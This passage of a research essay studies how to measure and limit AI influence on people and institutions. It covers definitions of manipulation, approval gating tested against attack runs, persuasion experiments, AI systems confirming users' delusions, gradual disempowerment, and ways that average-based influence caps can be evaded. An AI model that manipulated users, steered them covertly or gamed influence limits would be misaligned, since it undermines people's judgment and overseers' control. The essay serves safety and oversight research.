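They then replayed recorded runs to see when a system using the classes would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The system would have asked before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that separated reading from writing. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, only 9 more than the simple rule. All 11 extra catches came from treating website visits as a possible way for data to leak.

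Waghmare and Sufi's classes and Kovalenko and Redchych's labels both treat sending a message to outsiders as irreversible, because deleting the message doesn't make its readers forget it. Both therefore count changing what people know as an effect on the world, which a penalty on the AI's own abilities can miss. But a helpful email and a manipulative one belong to the same class. The classes also apply only to tools, so an adviser that influences its user through ordinary replies would never trigger a request for approval.

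## What makes influence illegitimate

To tell a helpful email from a manipulative one, we need a definition of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews existing definitions and finds that they draw on four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It focuses mainly on manipulation that no designer planned. For example, a language model can learn to manipulate from novels with manipulative characters, and a recommender system can learn to do so because training rewards clicks.

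### Possible marks of manipulation

An AI has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would earn it more reward during training. Carroll and colleagues report that Kenton and colleagues' definition of manipulation by language models includes a similar condition, that the person's response must benefit the AI. But an AI with random settings could produce a manipulative message by chance, so manipulation doesn't require an incentive. An AI can also have an incentive to influence people without manipulating them. For example, a program that chooses maths exercises for pupils needs an incentive to change what they believe about maths in order to be useful.

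Carroll and colleagues count an effect as intended if the AI behaves as if it had planned how that effect would serve an objective. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks recklessness can be enough, so a salesperson who wants a sale and is reckless about how to get it can manipulate a customer without meaning to. Intent also isn't enough to make influence illegitimate, since the maths program may plan its influence carefully. Carroll and colleagues are still reluctant to drop intent, because without it an AI that manipulated someone once while trying out random actions would count the same as one that did so reliably.

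Covertness is Susser and colleagues' main test. Carroll and colleagues also lean towards requiring it. They call influence persuasion if people know about it and accept it, and coercion if people know about it and don't accept it. Guilt-tripping is hard to fit into this scheme, because someone can see what a relative is doing, resent it and give in, even though refusing was an acceptable option. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treat covertness only as a common sign of manipulation. They also describe a hidden influence that seems benign. On some German motorways, painted lines get closer together before a hazard, which makes drivers feel they are speeding up, so they slow down.

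Regulators care most about harm, but some influence looks manipulative without clearly hurting anyone. For example, making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely because people don't bother to opt out. Honest advice can also turn out badly, so harm doesn't prove manipulation.

Gabriel and colleagues say that manipulation typically bypasses a person's ability to reason. Graphic pictures of the effects of smoking do this to some extent, since they give smokers no new information, yet they don't seem clearly manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give an example of manipulation that works through reasoning instead. Someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent crashes. You reason from these facts, but the speaker chose them to mislead you.

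Finally, influence may be illegitimate when the influencer lacks authority or consent. This would explain why a parent may work on a child's self-esteem when a stranger may not, and why people can ask a recommender system to push them towards learning more maths. But a passer-by who shouts that a food stall is on fire influences people legitimately without authority or consent, and a therapist can still manipulate a patient who has agreed to take their advice.

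Bengio and colleagues classify risks by their source. They count influence and manipulation as malicious use, along with cyberattacks, and risks to human autonomy as systemic, along with effects on jobs. If a software supplier deliberately installed STEERING in the licence office, that would be malicious use, whereas an office that gradually stopped judging for itself would face a systemic risk. Manipulation that an AI learned by accident would seem to belong in their third category, malfunctions.

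### The equal-channel argument

These marks concern the AI's training, its reasoning, what the person knows, how things turn out and how the two are related. The causal channel contains none of this. The argument against measuring illegitimate influence through the channel alone runs as follows:

1. Some measures use only the channel from the AI's message to the person's decision, together with a distribution over messages fixed in advance.
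2. Any such measure gives equal scores to two cases with equal channels.
3. SERVING and STEERING have equal channels.
4. SERVING is legitimate help and STEERING is illegitimate influence.
5. Therefore no such measure separates legitimate help from illegitimate influence.

The argument covers specificity with equal probabilities, channel capacity, effective information and variation of information. The second premise is true by definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must dispute the third or the fourth.

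The third premise holds even if the official follows the AI only 40% of the time, as long as the response depends only on the recommendation. It fails if the official learns from experience. An official who grew suspicious after twenty identical recommendations would respond differently under STEERING than under SERVING, so the two channels would begin to differ. But this helps only after the official has noticed the problem.

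The fourth premise depends on facts outside the example. If the official had asked for full licences for every stall during a festival, an AI that always recommended option 1 would be doing its job. Its behaviour would be the same as under STEERING, so even a measure of the AI's whole policy could not distinguish the two cases.

### What happens when a measure includes more

Weighting the recommendations by how often the AI actually makes them breaks the tie, but it gives STEERING, the illegitimate case, the lower score of zero. A regulator could instead treat low scores as suspicious, but an AI that chose its recommendation by rolling a four-sided die would pass that test. It would score 2 bits, the same as SERVING, even though the official would get the right decision only one time in four. Measuring actual variation doesn't require a prior view of what is legitimate, but it doesn't reliably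 distinguish legitimate influence from illegitimate influence.

Testers could instead describe the messages in finer detail, with separate values for tone, timing and truth. Two AIs that differ in style might then have different channels. The score would measure how much tone matters to the decision, not whether the tone was acceptable, so an earnest warning could score the same as a bullying one. SERVING and STEERING also send some identical messages, such as their recommendation to an official who wants to bring trade to the square.

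Separating the paths works better. In the fire-risk example, a regulator could allow influence through belief and forbid influence through pressure. The regulator would have to make that judgment, because the measure only gives the size of the influence along each path. The regulator would also need another rule for lies, because a false warning works through belief just as a true one does.

Measures that include the official's purposes come closest to what we want. Goal revelation and individual power both separate SERVING from STEERING, and individual power also catches SCRAMBLING. The official supplies much of the judgment these measures need, but someone must still decide which purposes count, and whether to use those from before or after the AI's influence. The measures also ignore the AI's methods, so an AI that frightened the official into the right decision with invented stories about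 accidents would score the same as an honest one.

Comparing an official's decisions with what they would choose if informed can deal with altered purposes, provided the official would give up a new purpose on learning how the AI had instilled it. Decisions under SERVING would always match the informed choice, while those under STEERING would match it one time in four. But it is hard to decide what the briefing should include, because extra facts can make a decision worse, as they may for a traveller who hears about every recent plane crash. "Informed" therefore has to mean something like "fairly informed", which is close to what the test was supposed to define. For some choices there may be no suitable briefing. Gabriel and colleagues cite Akhlaghi's argument that even rational persuasion can wrong someone deciding whether to become a parent, because it interferes with their discovering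 for themselves who they will become.

### Removing the incentive to control people

Some researchers have tried to change what an AI gains by influencing people, rather than measure how much it influences them. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with special nodes for the AI's decision and its reward. An AI has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to reward. To test for this incentive, we imagine that the AI could choose its effect on the variable separately from its action's other effects. The incentive exists if that choice would change the AI's expected reward.

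Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the AI's decision, through that variable, to the AI's reward. In their example, a recommender system is rewarded for clicks. The posts it shows change users' opinions, and those opinions affect what users click on, so the system may have an incentive to make users' opinions more extreme if that makes their clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, so that the chain no longer passes through the changed opinions.

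In the licence office, this test gives the same result for good and bad advisers. Suppose one AI earns reward when the decision meets the official's purpose, and another earns reward for every full licence. In both cases the recommendation affects the decision and the decision affects the reward, so both AIs have an incentive to control the decision. Another concept from Everitt and colleagues, the response incentive, distinguishes the two. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, and only the AI rewarded for meeting the purpose has a response incentive on the purpose. However, an AI rewarded for SCRAMBLING would also have a response incentive on the purpose.

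The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is. Instrumental control incentives leave out side effects. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) adds impact incentives, which include influence that doesn't increase the AI's reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this analysis into a training method. Designers first mark part of the world as delicate, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. They then choose a default action and estimate how the delicate part, Z, would develop after it. The AI's score for any other action a is

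score(a) = expected reward if the AI does a, but Z develops as it would under the default.

The AI can still respond to Z, but it gains nothing by changing Z. In one test, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, because its score is calculated as if the person were still blocking the short one.

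Designers of an AI for the licence office could mark the official's purpose as delicate. Suppose the AI earns 1 point whenever the decision meets the purpose. Under ordinary training, it could earn the point every time by persuading every official to want trade and then always recommending a full licence. If the score uses the purpose that the official held at the start, this strategy averages 0.25 points, while SERVING still earns 1. But the AI would also gain nothing from giving an official a good reason to change their purpose. If the designers marked the official's beliefs about fire risk as delicate too, the AI would gain nothing from correcting a dangerous mistake about that risk. The designers have to decide before training which changes of mind are off limits, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a neutral way to do this.

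Removing an AI's incentive to influence people doesn't stop it from influencing them. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a recommender system whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without noticeably reducing accuracy, but the preferences still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations. The method is safe only if unplanned effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be harmful. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that this may be true of political beliefs, because people hear from many sides, but they raise the possibility that the articles someone finds most interesting are the ones that would radicalise them.

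### What a self-interested adviser reveals

Another approach accepts that the AI has its own aims and asks how useful its advice can still be. Suppose 30% of food stalls are safe and the official wants to license only those. An AI inspects each stall, but it earns reward for every licence granted. It recommends granting a licence to every safe stall and to three in seven of the unsafe ones, and the official knows this. Half of the stalls it recommends are safe, so the official has no reason to reject them. (When the odds are even, the model lets the official follow the AI.)

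| Adviser | Stalls licensed | Decisions that are right | Information about safety (bits) | Specificity of advice for the decision (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested AI | 60% | 70% | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Honest AI | 30% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The self-interested AI gives the official some real information, but the official decides correctly no more often than without an adviser. The self-interested AI also influences the decision slightly more than the honest AI does.

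Economists call this kind of model Bayesian persuasion. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, extend it to n yes-or-no facts, where the person wants to guess each fact correctly and the AI wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. Let R₀ be the number of facts the person would expect to get right alone. They prove that, if the AI pursues its own aim as well as it can,

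expected number right with the AI's advice ≤ (n + R₀) / 2.

Someone who would get seven facts out of ten right alone can therefore expect to get at most 8.5 right with this AI, compared with ten with an honest one. Anyone can expect to get at least half right by choosing the likelier answers, so the advice can improve the result by at most 50%. If the facts are independent, it doesn't improve the result at all. If they are linked, the AI can't always slant its advice on each one separately, so some useful information can reach the person. Yachbes and Tardos construct a case with six facts in which the person gets about 26% more facts right.

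These figures are upper limits on what a person can gain. The person in the model never does worse than they would alone, but only because they know the AI's rule and can ignore it. If the AI recommended a licence for every stall and the official mistook it for an honest one, only 30% of decisions would be right.

The self-interested inspector is also a hard case for the marks of manipulation, because the official knows how the AI is trying to influence them, reasons perfectly and ends up no worse off than with no adviser. If the influence is illegitimate, it is because the AI serves its own interests when the office needed an inspector that worked for the office.

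### Small hidden effects and large open ones

In experiments, the size of an influence is a poor guide to whether it is covert or honest. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. After four ordinary weeks, some of the chatbots spent eight weeks arguing against their users' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

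The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on payments of $1,500 a month, they shifted support by 1 and 21 percentage points respectively, though the 1-point shift is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The gap is even wider in bits, because for small shifts the score grows roughly with the square of the shift. If half of people would vote yes anyway and a coin toss decides who receives the treatment, a 1-point shift scores 0.00007 bits and a 21-point shift scores 0.034 bits, more than 450 times as much. Any cap between these two scores would ban the open conversation and allow the hidden campaign.

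The experiment doesn't show that covertness makes persuasion weak, because the two groups also received very different amounts of argument. Four in ten people in the hidden campaign never encountered it, and the typical mention was 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present it favourably. The conversations moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the campaign on basic income. So hidden persuasion can have a larger effect when the subject comes up.

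Influence that few people would object to can also have large effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with expert human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. In another test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI instructed to explain what donations achieve raised it by 21.3 pence.

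The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much information it supplies. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think the AI had made things up (the correlation was 0.05). This is close to a real case of equal channels, since an AI that used facts and one that used made-up claims would get similar scores for influence.

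Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9. A score from the day of a conversation may therefore be a poor measure of lasting influence.

### Distorted judgment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* looks for bad influence directly, without measuring its size. It counts a conversation as disempowering to the extent that the conversation makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Losing a skill or deferring to an adviser doesn't count unless it has one of these results. The definition therefore includes a judgment about which influence is bad, as the equal-channel argument suggests it must.

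The researchers used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Transcripts rarely show what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for distortion, on a scale from none to severe. In conversations with moderate or severe potential, they also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written.

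| What the conversation could distort | Example of severe potential | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

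On a service with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the AI. The ratings are also approximate, because although more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, the scale has only four levels.

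In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average, so asking users whether they were satisfied would not have revealed the problem.

The AI most often distorted beliefs by agreeing with what the user already thought, for example that colleagues or government agents were persecuting them. A test that compared opinions before and after such a conversation might find little change, and so little influence. An honest AI would have tried to change these users' minds, and would have scored higher for influence if it had succeeded.

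## Influence on institutions

Courts, agencies and electorates combine many people's judgments into one decision, under rules that determine whose judgment counts. An AI that only slightly influences each person it advises can still have a large influence on the decision, especially if it advises all of them.

### A vote among 101 people

Suppose 101 people vote between two options, and one AI recommends the same option to everyone. Each voter follows the recommendation with probability 0.2 and otherwise tosses a fair coin. A vote therefore matches the recommendation with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p, the capacity of the channel from the AI to one voter is

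1 − h(0.4) = 0.029 bits.

On average 60.6 votes match the recommendation, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 4.9. The AI loses only if 50 or fewer match, which is more than two standard deviations below the average. The exact probability that the majority matches is

Σ C(101, k) 0.6ᵏ 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ = 0.979,

where k runs from 51 to 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters. The capacity of the channel from the AI to the outcome is therefore 1 − h(0.021) = 0.85 bits, about 29 times its capacity to influence one voter.

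A stricter limit for each person doesn't solve the problem, because a larger electorate offsets it. A cap of 0.001 bits per voter would still let each voter follow the AI 3.7% of the time. Among 10,001 such voters, the majority would match the recommendation 99.99% of the time.

If voters respond to the AI independently, its influence on the outcome can't exceed the sum of its influences on the voters, which is 2.9 bits here. But the sum can understate the AI's influence when it coordinates its advice. Suppose an agency settles a case if two officials reach the same finding, and sends it to a tribunal if they differ. The AI chooses the first official's recommendation at random, with equal odds. It gives the second official the same recommendation if it wants a settlement and the opposite one if it wants a tribunal. Both officials follow the advice. Each official is equally likely to reach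 either finding whatever the AI wants, so the AI's aim has 0 bits of influence on each of them, but it has 1 bit of influence on the outcome because it determines whether the findings match.

The two findings are synergistic causes, which standard methods often handle badly. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues compared their method with four others on a synergistic pair. Two gave the wrong answer, and the other two detected the influence but couldn't show whether it was synergistic.

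### When advisers differ

The AI's influence on the outcome falls sharply if voters have different advisers. In the table, each AI recommends either option with equal probability, independently of the others.

| Advisers | One AI's influence on a voter it advises (bits) | One AI's influence on the outcome (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One AI for all 101 voters | 0.029 | 0.85 |
| Two AIs, for 51 and 50 voters | 0.029 | 0.18 and 0.17 |
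| A separate AI for each voter | 0.029 | 0.0002 |

Having two suppliers helps less if their products tend to make the same recommendations. Suppose the two AIs agree 90% of the time because they learned from similar data. Each one's recommendation then carries 0.64 bits of information about the outcome, but a tester who set one AI's recommendation by intervention would still find an influence of only 0.18 or 0.17 bits. The rest comes from what the two products have in common, which testing one product at a time would not detect.

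Shared advice also weakens appeals. Suppose a trial judge and an appeal judge each follow an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, and the losing side appeals only when the trial judge's decision is wrong. If the judges use different AIs whose mistakes are independent, appeals correct 90% of the wrong decisions, so 1% of all cases end with the wrong decision. If both judges use the same AI and it repeats its mistakes, appeals correct none of them, and 10% of cases end with the wrong decision.

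The voting example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that voters decide independently, whereas scandals and economic news move many real voters together. An AI that could move an evenly divided electorate of a million independent voters by 1 percentage point in either direction, roughly the estimated effect of the hidden campaign in Velez and colleagues' experiment, would practically always decide the result. But if shared swings had a standard deviation of 3 points, the AI would produce the result it aimed for about 63% of the time, which is 0.05 bits of influence.

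The AI's influence also depends on the decision rule. If the 101 voters needed 68 votes to change the status quo, the AI could get a change adopted only 8% of the time, and its influence would fall from 0.85 to 0.04 bits. A tester therefore has to know an institution's rules as well as how its members respond to advice.

### Causal emergence and the choice of level

Some researchers argue that causes can be stronger in a coarse description of a system than in a detailed one. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi introduced this idea, called causal emergence, in 2013. They compared descriptions by their effective information, which is the mutual information between causes and effects when all causes are equally likely.

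Suppose a file in an office is on one of three desks or in the archive. Each day, a file on a desk moves to one of the three desks at random (possibly the same one), and an archived file stays where it is. If all four places are equally likely, the file's place today carries 0.81 bits of information about its place tomorrow. This quantity is called effective information. A coarser description records only whether the file is on a desk or in the archive. Today's state then determines tomorrow's, and if the two states are equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit. By this measure, 0.19 bits of causal strength emerge at the coarser level.

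Aaronson criticised the theory in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, and Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson had misunderstood it. Comolatti and Hoel mention the objection that effective information may be invalid because it requires equally likely causes. In the office example, this requirement produced the coarse description's gain by giving the archive a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4. If the four places stay equally likely, a file is open three times in four, and both descriptions carry 0.81 bits.

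*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, reports Dewhurst's related criticism that the theory describes better explanations but doesn't identify new causal powers. It also notes that investigators rarely know both a system's detailed workings and the right way to group its states. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) adds the condition that the coarse states must also predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy. "Open" would do poorly on this test because it leaves three desks to choose from.

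*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) scores each level by its determinism minus its degeneracy and credits the level with any gain over the one below, instead of looking for a single best level as the earlier version did. In the office, the four separate places score 0.41. Merging two desks raises the score by 0.17 to 0.58, and merging all three raises it by another 0.42 to 1. Hoel presents the new version as less dependent on background assumptions, but the calculations still make all states equally likely at each level, so they don't settle the dispute.

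The 101-voter result doesn't depend on causal emergence, because the full list of ballots carries 0.92 bits of information about the AI's recommendation, slightly more than the 0.85 bits in the majority decision. The influence looks small only when testers examine one ballot at a time. So the important choice in setting a limit is whether to measure influence on individual voters or on the group as a whole.

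Channel capacity also avoids the dispute, because merging outcomes cannot increase it. Limiting an AI's capacity to affect the complete record of an institution's decisions would therefore also limit its influence on every coarser summary of that record. The drawback is that a complete record includes trivia, such as the layout of letters.

A better choice would be to measure the AI's influence on decisions that bind people, across everyone it advises. An AI that drafts judges' opinions could shape the law without changing any verdict if later courts relied on its wording. For such a court, the limit should cover the legal rules in the opinions as well as the verdicts.

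### Gradual disempowerment

People can also lose control of an institution without any single decision looking wrong. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work, create and govern. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely, since people without economic power find it harder to influence the state. The argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities or an AI that tries to seize power.

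In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He argues that people would still own capital after their wages disappeared and could tax whatever AIs earned, and that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AIs what was coming and agree to prevent it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to aligned AIs that make them better than people do.

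*Also very rough response* defends the argument by suggesting that people may keep formal power but lose real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say over it. An AI that serves a government department may likewise serve the department's interests instead of those of the people nominally in charge. A commenter in the same discussion objects that English kings lost their power through rebellion and the threat of it, so their history looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual decline.

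Ownership may not protect people for long either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that property and contract rights sustain trade only while an AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules. The gains from trading with people approach zero as AI stops depending on them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, relies instead on politics, because people will keep the power to vote and regulate AI.

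Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline in human influence but none that slows it, even though people who feel threatened organise, resist and change the rules. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it assumes that people notice they are losing influence while they can still act. A good measure could help them notice in time.

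### Measuring a slow loss

Measuring each person's power separately could miss the loss of an entire election. Suppose a million people vote between two policies, each by an independent coin toss, and an AI then replaces the election with its own coin toss. A single vote decides such an election about once in 1,250 times, so a voter gets the policy they want 50.04% of the time with the election and 50% without it. Individual power, Heitzig and Potham's measure of how many goals a person can reliably attain, falls by only 0.002 bits for each voter when ζ = 2.

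In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham mention the alternative of measuring a group's collective power to attain collective goals. If the voters act together, they can get either policy for certain, so their collective power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After the AI takes over, each policy has a probability of 1/2 whatever they do, so their collective power is log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. This loss of 2 bits reflects what has happened much better.

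Collective power would also register a slow loss spread over many institutions. Suppose people can reliably choose between two policies in each of 100 unrelated institutions, and the probability of getting the one they choose falls by 1 percentage point a year. In the first year they lose 0.029 bits in each institution, or 2.9 bits in total. After 50 years the probability is 50% and they have lost 200 bits.

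The total loss of 200 bits is visible only against a fixed baseline. A review that compared each year with the last would show only losses of 2.9 to 5.7 bits. Simple addition also works only if the institutions are unrelated, but Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly that they affect each other.

If testers calculated empowerment from the rules, they could miss a loss of power entirely. A minister who may legally reject any recommendation has the same formal options whether or not the department would carry out the rejection. Testers would need to have the minister issue unexpected orders and check whether anything changed. Measuring collective power requires similar evidence, along with a model of how a group would act together. Such a model is hard to build, and 101 people can form more than 10³⁰ different groups.

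### Adding up power across people

In their main proposal, Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power Iₕ of each person h into a total:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξIₕ),

where ξ (xi), a positive number, sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. Each person adds a term to the sum that shrinks as their power grows, and a smaller sum means a higher total. Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, and adding an all-powerful person to the population doesn't change it.

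Some losses therefore can't be offset by gains to others. Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, so each person's term is 2^(−ξ). If one person falls to 0 bits, their term rises to 1, an increase of 1 − 2^(−ξ). Even unlimited power for k other people could remove only their k terms, worth k × 2^(−ξ) in total. They can't make up for the loss if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1.

With ξ = 2, unlimited gains to three people can't make up for one person losing their last bit. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

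The protection may be too weak in a large population. With ξ = 2, raising four people from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each can outweigh the same loss. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20. At that setting, one person with 1 bit of power would count about as much as a million people with 2 bits each, so an AI that maximised P would largely ignore anyone who wasn't among the weakest.

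The formula also doesn't solve the problem of the lost election. If n people have equal power I, then P = ξI − log₂ n. When each of them loses 0.002 bits, P falls by 0.002ξ, whatever n is. P is calculated only from each person's individual power, so it doesn't include what people can do together.

Another objection is that institutions give some people more power on purpose. The formula treats everyone alike, regardless of office. If a judge has 4 bits of power and a defendant has 1, moving 1 bit from the judge to the defendant raises their combined P from 2.0 to 3.7 when ξ = 2. Letting defendants influence their own verdicts could therefore count as an improvement. A full calculation would include the harm to everyone who depends on fair trials, but only if the AI's model of the world predicted that harm correctly.

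### Influence and authority

In an institution, legitimate influence depends largely on who has the authority to decide. Suppose a court's rules let an AI assign each case to any of 16 judges. The AI has 4 bits of influence over who hears a case, and it is allowed to use all of them. Suppose the same AI also slips a slanted phrase into half of its case summaries, which raises the chance of a conviction from 50% to 51%. That influence is only 0.00007 bits, but nobody authorised it. A single cap on bits high enough to allow the judge assignments would also allow the slanted phrases.

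Authority can also change while the causal channel stays the same. If the court repealed its rule and the AI kept assigning cases, the AI's influence would still be 4 bits but would no longer be legitimate. Testers therefore need to know what the rules allow the AI to decide, and whether whoever delegated the decision had the right to. For example, a council might be free to let an AI time the traffic lights, but a judge who must hear a case in person couldn't delegate that duty.

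Delegating power lawfully isn't enough if people can't take it back. *Also very rough response* describes two ways people could lose that ability in a government that relies on AI, even if the original delegation was lawful. If the AIs serve the state in general, officials may end up approving whatever the AIs propose. If the AIs serve one person, such as a president, a republic could become a personal dictatorship.

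A causal measure can help show whether the people with authority still control the result. Officials could occasionally reverse an AI's decision or withdraw a task from it, then check whether the institution complied. Someone would also have to examine how the AI got its authority, because an AI that advises a council on how much to delegate can influence the rules that make its later influence legitimate.

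## Turning a measure into a limit

A 0.1-bit limit on an AI's influence could apply to mutual information, which averages over the messages the AI actually sends, or to capacity, which doesn't depend on how often the AI sends each one. The rule has to specify which, because the two limits guarantee very different things.

### What each limit guarantees

Let P_c be the distribution of outcomes after message c, and p(c) the probability that the AI sends c. The overall distribution of outcomes is P̄ = Σ p(c) P_c, and

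I(C; E) = Σ p(c) D(P_c ‖ P̄),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Mutual information is therefore the average distance, in bits, between what follows a particular message and what happens overall. P̄ includes the outcomes of c itself, so the divergence of c is at most log₂(1/p(c)), and c adds at most p(c) log₂(1/p(c)) to the average. That product shrinks to zero as the message gets rarer. A message can have any effect at all and still pass an average limit if the AI sends it rarely enough.

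If the AI in the licence office locks 1% of applications, for example, the lock scores 0.08 bits, which is under a limit of 0.1 bits. The AI could lock up to 1.3% of applications before breaking the limit. But the choice between locking and not locking has a capacity of 1 bit, ten times the limit.

A capacity limit applies to every message separately. Let C be the capacity and Q the distribution of outcomes when the AI sends its messages with the frequencies that achieve C. No message can then diverge from Q by more than C. If one did, sending it slightly more often would raise the average above C, which is impossible because C is the maximum. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, review this result, which makes capacity the smallest worst-case divergence that any single reference distribution allows:

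C = min over Q of max over c of D(P_c ‖ Q).

Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into probabilities. If the capacity is at most b bits, then for every message and every event,

|P_c(event) − Q(event)| ≤ √(b ln 2 / 2).

With b = 0.1 the right-hand side is √(0.0347) = 0.186, so no message shifts the chance of any event by more than about 19 percentage points from the reference. The chance of an event under two different messages can differ by up to twice as much.

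| Capacity limit (bits) | Largest shift from the reference (percentage points) | Largest gap between two messages (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| 0.1 | 18.6 | 37.2 |
| 0.5 | 41.6 | 83.3 |

The bound is nearly tight at 0.1 bits. Suppose an AI can send one of two messages, and one leads to a licence 31.6% of the time and the other 68.4%. Its capacity is 0.1 bits, and the gap between the two probabilities is 36.8 percentage points.

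This guarantee holds, but Q is not what would happen without the AI. An AI that can only say "grant a full licence" has a capacity of zero, and Q is whatever follows from that message. Testers can fix this by counting silence as one of the messages. The outcome of every recommendation is then within 37 points of the outcome when the AI says nothing.

The guarantee also treats a shift of 18 points in the chance of a disaster like any other shift of 18 points. If an AI can send only two messages, one harmless and one that causes a disaster 18% of the time, its capacity is about 0.1 bits. A regulator worried about disasters could instead cap the divergence of order infinity, which van Erven and Harremoës define as the logarithm of the largest ratio between two distributions' probabilities. If the reference is silence, a cap of 0.1 bits means that the AI can't make any event more than 2^0.1 ≈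 1.07 times as likely as it is under silence. But that cap would also forbid advice that raised the chance of a full licence from 25% to 30%.

Even the ordinary capacity limit leaves little room for good advice. With four equally likely purposes and a capacity of 0.1 bits, an official relying only on the AI's message would decide correctly at most 42% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

### Estimating influence from below and from above

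To certify that an AI is within a limit, a tester needs an upper bound on its influence. Common neural estimators give lower bounds. One of the best known, MINE, trains a network called a critic to give high scores T to real pairs of message and response, and low scores to pairs matched at random. For any critic,

(average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over random pairs) ≤ mutual information,

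in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). A better critic brings the left-hand side closer to the truth, while one that has learned nothing gives every pair a score of 0, and the estimate is 0 too. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, point out that such a critic reads zero even on a channel that copies one of 256 symbols perfectly and so leaks 8 bits. They were studying leaks of private text, but the inequality is the same for influence. The effective empowerment that Song and colleagues estimated for language-model agents comes from subtracting one lower bound from another, so it isn't guaranteed to be a bound in either direction.

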